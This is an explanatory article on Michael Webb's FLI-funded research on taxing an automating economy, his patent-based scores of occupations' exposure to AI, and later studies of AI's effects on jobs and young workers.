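# Optimal Transition to the AI Economy: Michael Webb's 2015 research award and the economics since

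## The 2015 award and the question it asked

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, funded an economics research project called *Optimal Transition to the AI Economy*. The award of $76,318 went to Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford University. Webb proposed to work out which taxes and subsidies a government should use as an economy moves towards full automation, and how they should change over time. The paper in which he later credited the grant is instead about which occupations AI can affect.

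Economists who study automation usually start from the task, a single activity within a job, such as interpreting a medical test. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. Automation means that a machine or program takes over a task that people did, and the occupation can survive this because its other tasks remain. Exposure is a weaker idea, describing how far a technology can do an occupation's tasks or how far inventors are aiming it at them. A highly exposed occupation may lose no jobs if firms never adopt the technology, and Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, stressed that his measure of exposure does not capture adoption. The tax base is the income, spending or wealth on which a government levies a tax. Webb's project was about a tax base that might shrink while the claims on it grow.

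### The programme and its money

After FLI held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI planned to spend about $6 million of it on a first round of proposals, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that followed the selection closely. Open Philanthropy's staff reviewed the applications, concluded that FLI would have to reject promising ones if it had only $6 million, and added $1,186,000. In its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, FLI reported nearly 300 applicants and 37 winning teams, with funding for up to three years.

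FLI has published different totals for the grants. Its page for the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists $6.5 million to 37 researchers, while the announcement gives "about $7 million" and the *2016 Annual Report* gives $7.1 million. Musk's and Open Philanthropy's contributions add up to just under $7.2 million, which fits the higher figures better. Webb received roughly one percent of the money by any of these totals.

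The organisers advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which Open Philanthropy thought pushed budgets down. But FLI also recommended $1.5 million for a centre at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The only other award about jobs was $69,000 to the computer scientist Moshe Vardi for a summit on AI and the future of work.

Webb started his doctorate in 2014 and almost immediately turned all of his research towards AI because he thought it was the most important thing anyone could study, according to his interview in *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023). He then spent several years as a research scientist at Google DeepMind before becoming a senior aide to Rishi Sunak, the British politician who became prime minister in 2022. His brief included the economic response to COVID, AI and the science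 budget. In August 2023 he was hiring for Quantum Leap, a new organisation meant to help people acquire expertise faster.

In 2017 Webb asked his DeepMind colleagues a question that bears on the timing of any transition: when would an algorithm be able to write an undergraduate essay on the French philosopher Michel Foucault? They agreed on something like the 2040s, but a version of GPT-3 wrote him a passable one within about five years.

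### How progress might undermine itself

Webb's two-paragraph summary of the project, which Kumar (2016) published in *AI Researcher Michael Webb*, describes a trap. Some steps in the argument are more solid than others.

Webb begins from the premise that technological progress depends on people doing research, writing software and starting firms. He had evidence that progress requires more and more of this effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which he wrote with the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and John Van Reenen, calculates that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If each advance takes more work than the last, a policy that discourages work is more serious. The premise would weaken, though, if machines came to do much of the research themselves. Higher taxes would not make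 a program work less, although its owner may invest less. Webb does not discuss this case in the summary.

He adds that, in general, people put in less effort the more the state taxes it. The hedge "in general" is fair because a tax makes extra work less rewarding but also leaves people poorer, and some of them respond by working more.

As automation advances, less skilled people could need more redistribution to maintain their living standards. They could lose work altogether, and people without work could eventually form the majority of the population. Webb expects those who are still productive to fund this support, so their tax burden must rise as the unemployed share grows. Progress therefore creates a need for taxes that discourage the effort it depends on. The former British cabinet minister Darren Jones raised part of this concern in September 2026, warning that automation could cut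 tax revenue while raising welfare costs, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026).

Webb writes that most of the steps in his argument "could" happen, but that the tax burden on the productive "must" be higher. That seems too strong. An automated economy still produces income, and if much of it goes to the owners of machines and the government can tax them, the burden could fall partly or entirely on that income instead of on people's effort.

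Webb presented the trap as how things look "at first glance". He thought some paths of tax and subsidy policy might leave people vastly better off a few decades later than others would, and some might avoid the trap entirely. The project was to characterise the optimal policy path, which is the sequence of taxes and transfers over time that gives the highest social welfare under a stated model.

The policy has to be a path over time, because a tax today changes how fast the economy advances and therefore how much income there is to tax in twenty years. A government could keep taxes low at first and hope to support everyone at modest rates later, out of a much richer economy, but people who lose their work early would get little support. It could also tax high earnings and use some of the money to subsidize research, the kind of effort the argument most depends on. Which mix is best depends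 on the model, and FLI published none. The technical abstract in its profile of Webb repeats the summary word for word.

The project was ambitious for a $76,318 award. Webb wrote that it would "answer directly the question of how we maximize the societal benefit of ..." Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 the economists behind the statement "We Must Act Now" still considered their field dangerously behind on the economics of transformative AI.

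### A worked example

A toy calculation gives a feel for how hard the trap could bite. It is an illustration and does not come from Webb.

Suppose that a fraction *u* of people have no work. Everyone else earns the same wage. The government pays each person without work a benefit worth 40% of that wage, and it raises the money with a flat tax on wages at rate *t*. Per head of population, it spends 0.4*u* of a wage and collects *t*(1 − *u*) of a wage. The budget balances when

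*t* = 0.4*u* / (1 − *u*)

| Share of people without work | Tax rate on wages | Share of the wage a worker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 96% |
| 30% | 17% | 83% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 70% | 93% | 7% |

The required tax rate rises gently at first and then very steeply, because each person who loses work starts drawing the benefit and stops paying tax on wages. The rate reaches 100% when about 71% of people are out of work, and beyond that no tax on wages can pay for the benefit. The financial incentive to work disappears before that, at 60%, when a worker keeps 40% of the wage, the same amount the government pays a person with no job. Above 60%, anyone with a choice is better off not working.

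These numbers depend on some strong assumptions, two of which make the example look too grim. One is that the government taxes only wages. If the owners of machines earned as much in total as all the workers did, and the government taxed both at the same rate, the tax base would double and the 93% in the last row would drop to about 47%. The other is that wages never rise. If automation doubled the pay of the people still in work while the benefit kept its old purchasing power, the rate would also drop to about 47%.

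The example is also too optimistic because it assumes that effort does not respond to the tax. In the row where half the population has no work, if the 40% tax led workers to earn a tenth less, the government would have to raise the rate to about 44% to pay the same benefit, which might reduce earnings again. The formula also leaves out technological progress, so it cannot show the loss that worried Webb most, the growth that never happens because people stopped trying. Including that loss requires a model of how effort turns into new technology over time.

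### Webb's views in April 2015

About three months before FLI announced the awards, Webb discussed the practical side of automation with Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, the funder, paraphrased the discussion in *A conversation with Michael Webb, April 3, 2015* (2015), so the wording is not Webb's own.

Webb expected automation to arrive first where many workers perform a small number of tasks and the necessary technology already exists. Retail cashiers were his clearest case. According to the figures in the notes, Britain lost more than half of its cashier jobs between 2007 and 2014, mainly to self-checkout machines. Cashiers had no union to organise resistance, and turnover was so high that shops could replace them with machines as they left. He expected the same in the United States. His list also included paralegal work, medical imaging, security services, and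 oil and gas, where routine tasks are dangerous and companies have money to invest. He was less sure about teaching, where online courses might change jobs without eliminating them.

Webb expected plumbing to be hard to automate, since no two buildings are alike, and he thought the public might insist on human judges, politicians and actors, and on hearing a diagnosis from a person. Much of this is about self-checkout and robots more than machine learning. When Webb used the text of patents to measure exposure to AI a few years later, he found that high-wage occupations were the most exposed.

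Webb named unions and professional licensing as things that might slow automation. Unions can organise resistance, although the high wages they win also give firms a stronger reason to replace their members. Licensed professions can refuse to let machines do their work. Webb thought machine learning could in principle take over many of a doctor's functions, especially diagnosis, but that medical institutions might refuse to allow it to protect doctors' jobs. He believed the same of lawyers, and thought software could already write legal briefs as well as humans, a generous assessment of the software available in 2015. When Rodriguez and colleagues interviewed him eight years later, he still expected professional bodies to be good at delaying automation.

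These barriers matter for the tax problem because *u* in the formula above depends on what employers actually adopt. If licences protect doctors and lawyers while cashiers lose their jobs, low-paid workers will need redistribution first, and the government can keep taxing those high earners for a while. If people in the protected professions lose their jobs too, the tax base will shrink much more.

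Webb also doubted that automation would benefit society in the short or medium term, because it might destroy jobs. He suggested that a philanthropist might fund research on that question before trying to speed up automation. He cited the economist Carlota Perez, who has argued that a few decades of dislocation and unemployment typically follow a major technological revolution. The economy then reorganises and produces new jobs at a similar skill level, often too late for the people who lost the old ones. Whether the current boom would follow this pattern was, for Webb, an important unknown. The answer matters greatly for policy, because a government facing a few bad decades could borrow and repay once work returned, but a permanent loss of work, the case in Webb's project summary, needs a permanent source of revenue.

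He thought some automation would be useful, such as automating cell counting in biology laboratories and expanding computer-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for people who cannot afford a therapist. He also warned that confident predictions about what machines would never do had often been wrong, citing chess and self-driving cars.

### What the grant produced

Kumar's October 2016 profile lists two courses under Webb's award, "Long-Term thinking about AI" and "Automation and AI". Both were part of the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), which FLI also supported with a separate grant of $88,050.

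The main research output came later. In the May 2019 draft of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb thanks FLI for financial support and gives the grant number, 2016-158713 (5388). He posted a 61-page draft under the same title in November 2019 and revised it in January 2020. The paper's measure of which occupations AI can affect would be useful to someone designing a tax path, since it suggests whose earnings are at risk, but Webb does not derive a tax or a subsidy from it.

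FLI's annual reports list what its grantees published. The 2016 report lists nothing by Webb, and neither does the *2017 Annual Report*, which sorts publications by grantee. The selection of his work that Rodriguez and colleagues printed in 2023 includes the exposure paper and the one on ideas getting harder to find. Stanford's economic policy institute picked out the same two projects when it introduced him as a speaker in *In Conversation With Michael Webb*. None of these lists includes a paper by Webb on the optimal path of taxes and subsidies.

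## How Webb measured which jobs AI can affect

To find out which jobs AI can affect, Webb used patents to see what inventors were trying to make it do. If many AI patents are for diagnosing diseases, an occupation that involves diagnosing diseases is exposed. Webb set out this measure in his May 2019 draft. By the January 2020 revision he had added a model of automation, tests on robots and software, and a projection of AI's effect on wages, which requires much stronger assumptions than the measure does.

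Earlier researchers had mostly relied on experts' opinions about what machines could do. Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that he preferred to rely on people who had risked money on being right. Filing a patent costs roughly $10,000 to $20,000, so inventors tend to file only when they are fairly confident that their invention will work. Patents also usually come before adoption, sometimes by years, and they go back far enough to try the method on older technologies. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also sees an advantage in patents covering applications someone has already developed. But companies also file patents to block rivals, and many useful inventions are never patented. Webb accepted that patents have many faults as a measure and hoped that different methods would agree on what matters.

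### From patent titles to a score

Webb searched Google Patents for AI patents, counting any whose title or abstract contained "neural network", "deep learning", "reinforcement learning", "supervised learning", "unsupervised learning" or "generative model". He found 16,485. Similar searches found about 114,000 patents for robots and 1.37 million for software. He defined AI as programs that learn from examples or from trial and error, and software as programs in which a person writes out every step.

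He then used only the titles, because a title usually names what an invention is for, while the rest of a patent is full of technical detail. A parsing program picked out each verb and its direct object, so "Method for diagnosing diseases" became the pair (diagnose, disease). Many titles produced no pairs. "Methods and apparatus for reinforcement learning", for example, has no verb with a direct object. Webb got 8,264 pairs, about one for every two patents.

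The same program extracted pairs from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which describes each occupation's tasks in ordinary sentences. One of a doctor's tasks is to "Interpret tests to diagnose patient's condition", which gives (interpret, test) and (diagnose, condition). Most occupations have 20 to 40 pairs.

Inventors and labour officials often use different words for the same thing. Webb matched their words using WordNet, a Princeton database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of concepts. This let him match "mammals" in a patent with "animals" in a job description, which a thesaurus would miss because the words are not synonyms. He grouped the nouns at level 3 of the hierarchy. Higher-numbered levels have narrower categories, which keep more of the meaning but lose words that are too general to fit in them. At level 5 he would have lost more than a quarter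 of the pairs from O\*NET. His overall results were very similar at levels 2, 4 and 5.

Each pair then gets a score, which is its relative frequency among the pairs from the patent titles:

*rf*(*c*, *t*) = *f*(*c*, *t*) / Σ *f*(*c*, *t*)

Here *t* is a technology, *c* is a verb paired with a category of nouns, and *f*(*c*, *t*) is the number of times that pair occurs in the titles of patents for *t*. The sum in the denominator runs over all the pairs for that technology. If pairs like (diagnose, condition) make up 0.1% of the AI pairs, their score is 0.001.

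An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of these scores:

Exposure(*i*, *t*) = Σₖ [*w*(*k*, *i*) × *R*(*k*, *t*)] / Σₖ [*w*(*k*, *i*) × *n*(*k*)]

In this formula *i* is the occupation and *k* is one of its tasks, and both sums run over all the tasks in the occupation. *R*(*k*, *t*) is the sum of the *rf* scores of the pairs in task *k*, and *n*(*k*) is the number of those pairs. The weight *w*(*k*, *i*) is the average of O\*NET's ratings of the task's frequency, importance and relevance in the occupation, scaled so that an occupation's weights add up to one.

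### A worked score

Webb illustrates the method with precision agriculture technicians, who use satellite positioning and mapping software to help farmers manage their fields. He lists six of the occupation's 22 tasks. The scores in the table are multiplied by 100, so they are percentages of all AI pairs.

| Task, shortened | Weight *w* | Pairs and their scores | Sum *R* | Pairs *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
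| Develop soil sampling grids or identify sampling sites | 0.050 | develop grid 0.050, identify site 0.234, test characteristic 0.084 | 0.368 | 3 |
| Document and maintain records | 0.049 | maintain record 0.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Analyze geospatial data to determine implications for farming | 0.048 | analyze data 0.469, determine implication 0.837 | 1.306 | 2 |
| Apply information to reduce environmental impacts | 0.048 | apply information 0.000, reduce impact 0.151 | 0.151 | 2 |
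| Install, calibrate or maintain sensors | 0.045 | maintain sensor 0.000 | 0.000 | 1 |
| Identify areas that need pesticide by analyzing data | 0.038 | identify area 0.234, analyze data 0.469, determine movement 0.502 | 1.205 | 3 |

Multiplying each weight by *R* and adding up gives 0.134. Doing the same with *n* gives 0.550. The first divided by the second is about 0.24, or 0.0024 before multiplying by 100. This result covers only six tasks, which carry about 28% of the occupation's total weight. Webb's chart of the scores for all occupations runs from 0 to about 0.002, so the other sixteen tasks probably pull the average down.

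In the table, "identify site" and "identify area" have the same score, presumably because WordNet puts sites and areas in one category. Some AI patents probably do mention maintaining something, despite the zeros. To save computing time, Webb kept only the most frequent pairs, which together make up 80% of the total, so any rarer pair would score zero. He found that moving the cut-off did not change his overall results.

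The formula averages over pairs rather than tasks, so the wording of a job description affects the score. The pesticide task has the lowest weight of the six but counts more than twice as much as keeping records, because its description contains three usable verbs and the record-keeping description contains one. If each task counted only by its weight, the six tasks would score about 0.20. Descriptions also change, and O\*NET OnLine's *Precision Agriculture Technicians* now lists a 23rd task, operating drones to photograph crops, which has no importance rating yet.

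The scores are also based on small counts. Of the 8,264 AI pairs, the highest score in the table, 0.837%, represents at most about 70, and "develop grid" represents at most four. If a few inventors had chosen different titles, a task's score could have changed noticeably. Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that measures like his were "very noisy", and he thought it safer to average over groups of jobs than to trust the score of a single job.

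*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* points out that a verb and a noun can also lose the meaning of the sentence they came from. Webb acknowledged that he was clearly wrong to rate elevator installers as highly exposed to robots. Word pairs make such mistakes easy because they leave out where and how somebody does the work.

Webb also checked the AI scores against a study by Dana Remus and Frank Levy, who had interviewed lawyers and technologists and then rated by hand how much automation each kind of legal work would face. His scores agreed with their ratings for 95.4% of the work, weighted by the hours that law firms billed. But Remus and Levy had rated six of the eight categories compared as facing only a light impact, so a method that gave every category zero would have been right for about 64% of the hours. All of the improvement over that came from one category,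 legal analysis and strategy.

The comparison also left out document review, the only category for which Remus and Levy expected a strong impact. AI patents for this work existed, but their titles used phrases like "providing electronic discovery", which the program could not match to "review documents". Webb suggested that a more sophisticated matching method might catch such cases but would be less transparent.

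### Why automation can raise demand for a job

Workers in an occupation with a high score may gain or lose. When machines take over some of the occupation's tasks, firms need fewer people for each unit of output, which economists call the displacement effect. But there is also a productivity effect. The output becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it, and firms need more people for the remaining tasks.

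Suppose a service takes ten hours of human work and a machine starts doing two of them. Total human hours fall if sales stay the same, and return to their original level if customers buy 25% more. If sales rise by more than that, the occupation grows despite the automation.

Webb's favourite example, which he credits to the economist James Bessen, is the cash machine. It took over the task of handing out money, so each bank branch needed fewer staff and became cheaper to run. Banks then opened many more branches, and the total number of branch staff rose. The staff spent more of their time on other services.

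In Webb's model, the outcome depends on two elasticities of substitution, which measure how easily one input can replace another in production. The first is between occupations. If the work of one occupation can easily replace the work of another, an occupation that becomes cheaper takes business from the others. If the economy needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, demand for the cheaper one grows little, and displacement dominates. The second is between tasks within an occupation. If a machine makes one task cheap but cannot replace the human tasks, extra output requires more human work. If it can replace them, firms use the machine instead.

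Webb simulated an economy with two occupations and automated a task in one of them. Demand for that occupation rose when rho, a parameter that increases with how easily the two occupations can replace each other, was above 0.5, and fell when it was below. This threshold is specific to the simulation, not an estimate for any real economy. But the simulation shows that the same invention could have opposite effects on two occupations with the same exposure score.

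### The tests on robots and software

Since theory allows either result, Webb studied the effects of earlier technologies. He used the same method to score occupations for their exposure to robots and software, and compared the scores with what happened to American jobs between 1980 and 2010.

Some of the individual results look right. Parking lot attendants, who recorded number plates and issued tickets, were highly exposed to software, and machines have replaced most of them. Barbers and podiatrists were not exposed. The robot scores also agree fairly well with a more recent index. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) ranks 332 occupations, and its ranking has a correlation of 0.79 with Webb's.

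For the statistical test, Webb divided the workforce into cells, each containing one occupation in one industry, such as welders in car manufacturing. He included industry fixed effects to compare occupations within the same industry. Without them, the decline of an entire industry, such as textiles, could look like an effect of robots. He also controlled for other characteristics of the occupations.

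More exposed occupations did worse. The table gives the differences associated with moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure. These differences vary with the specification.

| Technology | Change in share of employment | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 9% to 18% lower | 8% to 14% lower |
| Software | 7% to 11% lower | 2% to 6% lower |

The employment figures are percentages of an occupation's share of its industry's workforce, not percentage points. With a 9% to 18% fall, an occupation that would otherwise have made up 10% of the workforce would make up 8.2% to 9.1%.

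This is decent evidence that the measure captures something real, and that displacement was the stronger effect on average for these two technologies. It does not prove that robots or software caused the declines. Webb measured what inventors were aiming at and did not observe which firms bought the technology. Cheap imports, weaker unions or moving work abroad could have hit the same occupations over the same thirty years, and statistical controls remove only the part of these influences that they capture. Causation could also run partly the other way, if inventors aimed at jobs where labour was expensive or hard to find.

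The job descriptions come from O\*NET, which did not exist in 1980, so its task lists describe occupations that computers had already changed. If software took over a task completely in the 1980s, the lists may omit it, which would make the occupation look less exposed than it was.

### Who is exposed to AI

Webb found that exposure to robots is highest in low-paid occupations and exposure to software is highest in middle-paid ones. Exposure to AI rises with pay until around the 90th percentile, then drops at the very top, where chief executives have low scores.

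| More exposed to AI | Less exposed to AI |
|---|---|
| Clinical laboratory technicians | Animal caretakers |
| Chemical engineers | Food preparation workers |
| Optometrists | Mail carriers |
| Power plant operators | College professors |
| Dispatchers | Arts and entertainment performers |

Highly exposed jobs involve a lot of looking at images, spotting faults or controlling a system with measurable goals. These tasks suit programs that learn from examples. A power plant keeps plenty of data, and an algorithm gets immediate feedback on whether it has saved energy. Running a team is less suitable because conversations often go unrecorded and success may take months to become clear. Webb also pointed out that an algorithm can act only through the electronic systems people connect it to, whereas a manager can walk into somebody's office.

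This explains why his results for AI differ so much from those for software. A programmer can write down the steps for tracking stock but not for recognising a face. Economists call the first kind of task routine and the second non-routine. Learning programs can do some non-routine tasks, and many well-paid jobs consist largely of non-routine analysis. Work that depends on personal relationships scored low for all three technologies.

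Older workers were more exposed to AI than younger ones. In the 2019 draft, average exposure was lowest at the start of working life and peaked at about 40, partly because many highly exposed occupations required long education and experience. The youngest workers were the most exposed to software and robots. Men were more exposed than women to all three technologies. Utilities, agriculture and manufacturing had high AI exposure scores.

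These results reflect AI as inventors saw it before 2020, when few were patenting systems that write. For example, nearly all of lawyers' tasks in the 2019 draft have an AI score of zero, but Webb named lawyers among the exposed professions when he spoke to Rodriguez and colleagues in 2023. By then, GPT-4 felt to him like "a completely different thing" from the AI he had studied. Other economists have used the scores, including Acemoglu et al., who made them one of three measures of AI exposure.

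### From exposure to wages

The 2019 draft warned readers not to treat the scores as predictions of automation or job losses. Astronomers had a high score, for instance, but AI seemed more likely to help them than to replace them. A program that diagnoses diseases could replace doctors, make them more accurate or lead them to specialise in something else. Webb also listed effects that his method misses altogether:

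- New technology creates tasks and occupations, as the car did for mechanics.
- It can destroy demand from a distance, as the car did for horse breeders.
- Firms can redesign a process so that nobody needs to do the old task. A ticket barrier replaces an inspector without walking through the train.

By the January 2020 revision, Webb was willing to estimate how AI would affect wage inequality. He took the relationship between exposure and wages that he had estimated for the older technologies and applied it to the AI scores. The 90:10 ratio, which is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, would fall by 4% if AI affects exposed occupations as software did, and by 9% if it affects them as robots did.

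Inequality would fall in this projection because AI would hold back the wages of well-paid analysts and engineers, even if no one at the bottom became better off. But the gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles would widen, since the best-paid people have low exposure to AI and Webb expected no effect on the top 1%.

All of this assumes that AI will substitute for workers in the long run, as robots and software did. Webb states this openly, but it is a large assumption, because his own model allows automation to raise demand for an occupation. Demand for chemical engineers may rise, as it did for bank staff, rather than fall, as it did for parking attendants. Licensing could also protect the pay of some exposed professions for a while.

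The historical estimates are also limited because they compare occupations with each other. They can suggest that engineers' wages will fall relative to cleaners' wages, but not whether wages as a whole will rise or fall. The change in overall wages matters at least as much for the tax problem that Webb set himself in 2015. A government could accept a smaller gap between engineers and cleaners if both were earning more, but it would have trouble if the gap shrank because its high earners had become poorer and were paying less tax.

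The 90:10 ratio also covers only wages. If firms save money on engineers and pass the savings to their owners, inequality of total income could increase even as the ratio falls.

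## Whether the predicted effects on jobs have appeared

Webb projected that AI would hold down the wages of well-paid workers relative to those of low-paid ones. Studies of Europe and the United States have found no clear sign of this so far. The most striking change since 2022 is that firms have been hiring fewer Americans in their early twenties for jobs exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused. They also measure exposure differently, and only some use Webb's scores.

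### Measures that disagree about jobs

In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, applied Webb's scores to American workers and, like Webb, found that better-paid and better-educated people were the most exposed. Other measures show the same broad pattern but often rate different jobs as exposed. *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared Webb's scores with a set by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Webb later described to Rodriguez and colleagues a third set, from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues.

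| Measure | Starting point | Among the most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Webb | Titles of AI patents | Livestock farmers, farm managers, train drivers |
| Felten and colleagues | AI's progress from 2010 to 2015, linked to 52 human abilities | Mathematicians, finance professionals, software developers |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Ratings of each task by GPT-4 and by people | Translators, journalists, writers |

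The first two rows use European occupational groups, which are broader than the American occupations Webb scored. The rank correlation between these two measures is only 0.20, where 1 means they put occupations in the same order and about 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation between Webb's AI scores and his own software scores is much higher, at 0.64.

Webb said that exposure in the Eloundou study follows almost exactly the same pattern across wages as in his own. He found this reassuring, and it does support the claim that AI can do much of what well-paid people do. But two measures can give the same result for a wage group while differing on which jobs within it are exposed. That difference may matter less to a finance ministry worried about its tax base than to a student choosing a career.

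Inventors usually know the field they patent in, whereas the people who rate tasks are rarely experts in every job they rate. But patents are a better guide to older kinds of AI than to language models. Before language models, a company that wanted AI to do something new had to collect data and train a system, and it might well patent the result. Now someone can ask a language model to draft a contract without anyone filing a patent, so a measure based on patents can miss that use. Webb's patents also came too early to cover many uses of AI for writing. Secretaries and university teachers are among his five least exposed groups in Europe, while Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, chose office clerks and teachers for their study of jobs highly exposed to chatbots.

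Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, kept the patents but replaced the word pairs with embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of a patent's list **a** and a task's list **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

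The closer this is to 1, the more alike the two texts are. The method could in principle match "providing electronic discovery" with "review documents", which Webb's program could not. But it is harder to see why an embedding has matched two texts. Webb also had to judge the jobs of 1980 by modern descriptions. Schmidt and colleagues avoided this by having a language model write task descriptions for each decade from 1850 to 2010, though the model may be wrong about what a clerk did in 1910.

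They also found that over the twentieth century, employment fell in occupations with high average exposure, but less so where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. When a technology takes over one task completely, workers can move their time to the tasks that remain. Webb's score doesn't capture this difference because it is an average. A job in which a technology slightly speeds up every task could have the same score as a job in which it takes over a single task.

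Schmidt and colleagues forecast that AI will shift demand towards jobs that pay less and require less education, reversing the trend of the last century. Webb's projection is in the same direction, but the agreement results partly from the assumptions behind each. Schmidt and colleagues assumed that AI will automate cognitive tasks that need little experience, and Webb assumed that it will replace workers as robots and software did.

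### Tests of Webb's own scores

In the most direct test, Albanesi and colleagues tracked employment from 2011 to 2019 in 15 euro-area countries and the United Kingdom, dividing each country's workforce by occupation and broad sector. Moving 25 percentiles up Webb's ranking of exposure to AI was associated with a 2.6% increase in an occupation's share of employment. The growth came from occupations with highly educated workers, where the increase was 3.1%. The relationship was not significant for less educated groups.

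This is the opposite of what displacement would produce, but it is fairly weak evidence that AI created jobs. Demand for educated workers may have been growing for other reasons, and Albanesi and colleagues do not claim a causal effect. The simple totals are also less encouraging than the regression, since the 40 occupations with the lowest Webb scores gained more employment share than the 40 with the highest.

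They found no overall relationship between exposure and wages, which Webb's projection was about. Their data recorded only which tenth of the pay distribution a worker was in, so they could easily have missed a modest change. Among occupations with highly educated workers, the more exposed ones moved up the pay ranking slightly, whereas Webb's projection implied that they would fall.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues studied nearly all online job advertisements in the United States from 2010 to 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022). They calculated each workplace's exposure to AI from the occupations it was hiring for at the start, and left out industries that mainly supply AI. With Webb's scores, workplaces that were one standard deviation more exposed (a large difference) later had about 17% lower growth in advertisements for non-AI jobs. When they compared workplaces within the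 same firm, the gap shrank to about 2%, and in one version of the analysis the more exposed workplaces had higher growth.

The Felten scores gave more consistent results, with less hiring in every version. When Acemoglu and colleagues controlled for Webb's software scores, the estimates for his AI scores were also negative in all eight versions, although some were too small to distinguish from zero. So there is some evidence that exposed workplaces were cutting back on hiring, especially after 2014, when their use of AI grew rapidly. But Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations, and concluded that AI was still too small to matter at that scale.

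Neither study is strong evidence against Webb's predictions. He estimated the effects of robots and software over thirty years, and both studies end before language models were widely used. Webb's scores are less useful for the period since then, because they contain so little about writing.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on language models comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They measured exposure mainly with the Eloundou ratings and got similar results with five other measures, which did not include Webb's.

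They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations now have 89 and the others 110, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has hardly diverged, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

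The losses also varied with how people use AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Young people's employment fell in jobs where people commonly had Claude do the task, and this relationship was weaker for older workers. Young people's employment did not fall in jobs where people commonly used Claude for help, and workers over 40 in those jobs did slightly better.

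Several economists have proposed other explanations. Iscenko and Curto Millet pointed to the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms they could follow back to 2018.

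| What the comparison controls for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth relative to the least, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates make no difference here, but the measure of sensitivity to them dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. In their February reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the three economists argued that rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why beginners suffered most. The gap has kept widening since rates began to fall.

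Controlling for education matters more, halving the estimate. With all three controls, the remaining gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But education could be either a rival explanation or part of how AI harms young workers' job prospects. The control is appropriate if school closures in the pandemic left new graduates less prepared, since that is unrelated to AI. But if language models replace the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, the control removes part of AI's effect. Exposed young workers also fell behind in occupations where few people have degrees, so a problem with graduates cannot be the only explanation.

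Frank and colleagues' objection is partly right too. Exposed jobs did unusually well in the pandemic, and some of the later fall reversed that gain. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of the fall brought it back to its earlier level by late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

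A bigger worry is that ADP's clients may not resemble the rest of the country, because they are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs grew by about 13 points in the ADP data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey it grew by about 2 points, and the margin of error includes zero. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate of AI's effect on young workers nationwide. AI is still probably part of the reason young people are struggling, because the losses line up with automation and continue to grow.

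The Danish evidence is harder to reconcile with AI as the cause. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch. Two years after the launch, they could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2%.

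Denmark also had a decline in early-career employment in exposed jobs. If AI were replacing beginners, the decline should be larger at firms that had adopted AI than at firms that hadn't. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such difference, even at firms that encouraged workers to use chatbots, paid for the chatbots and provided training.

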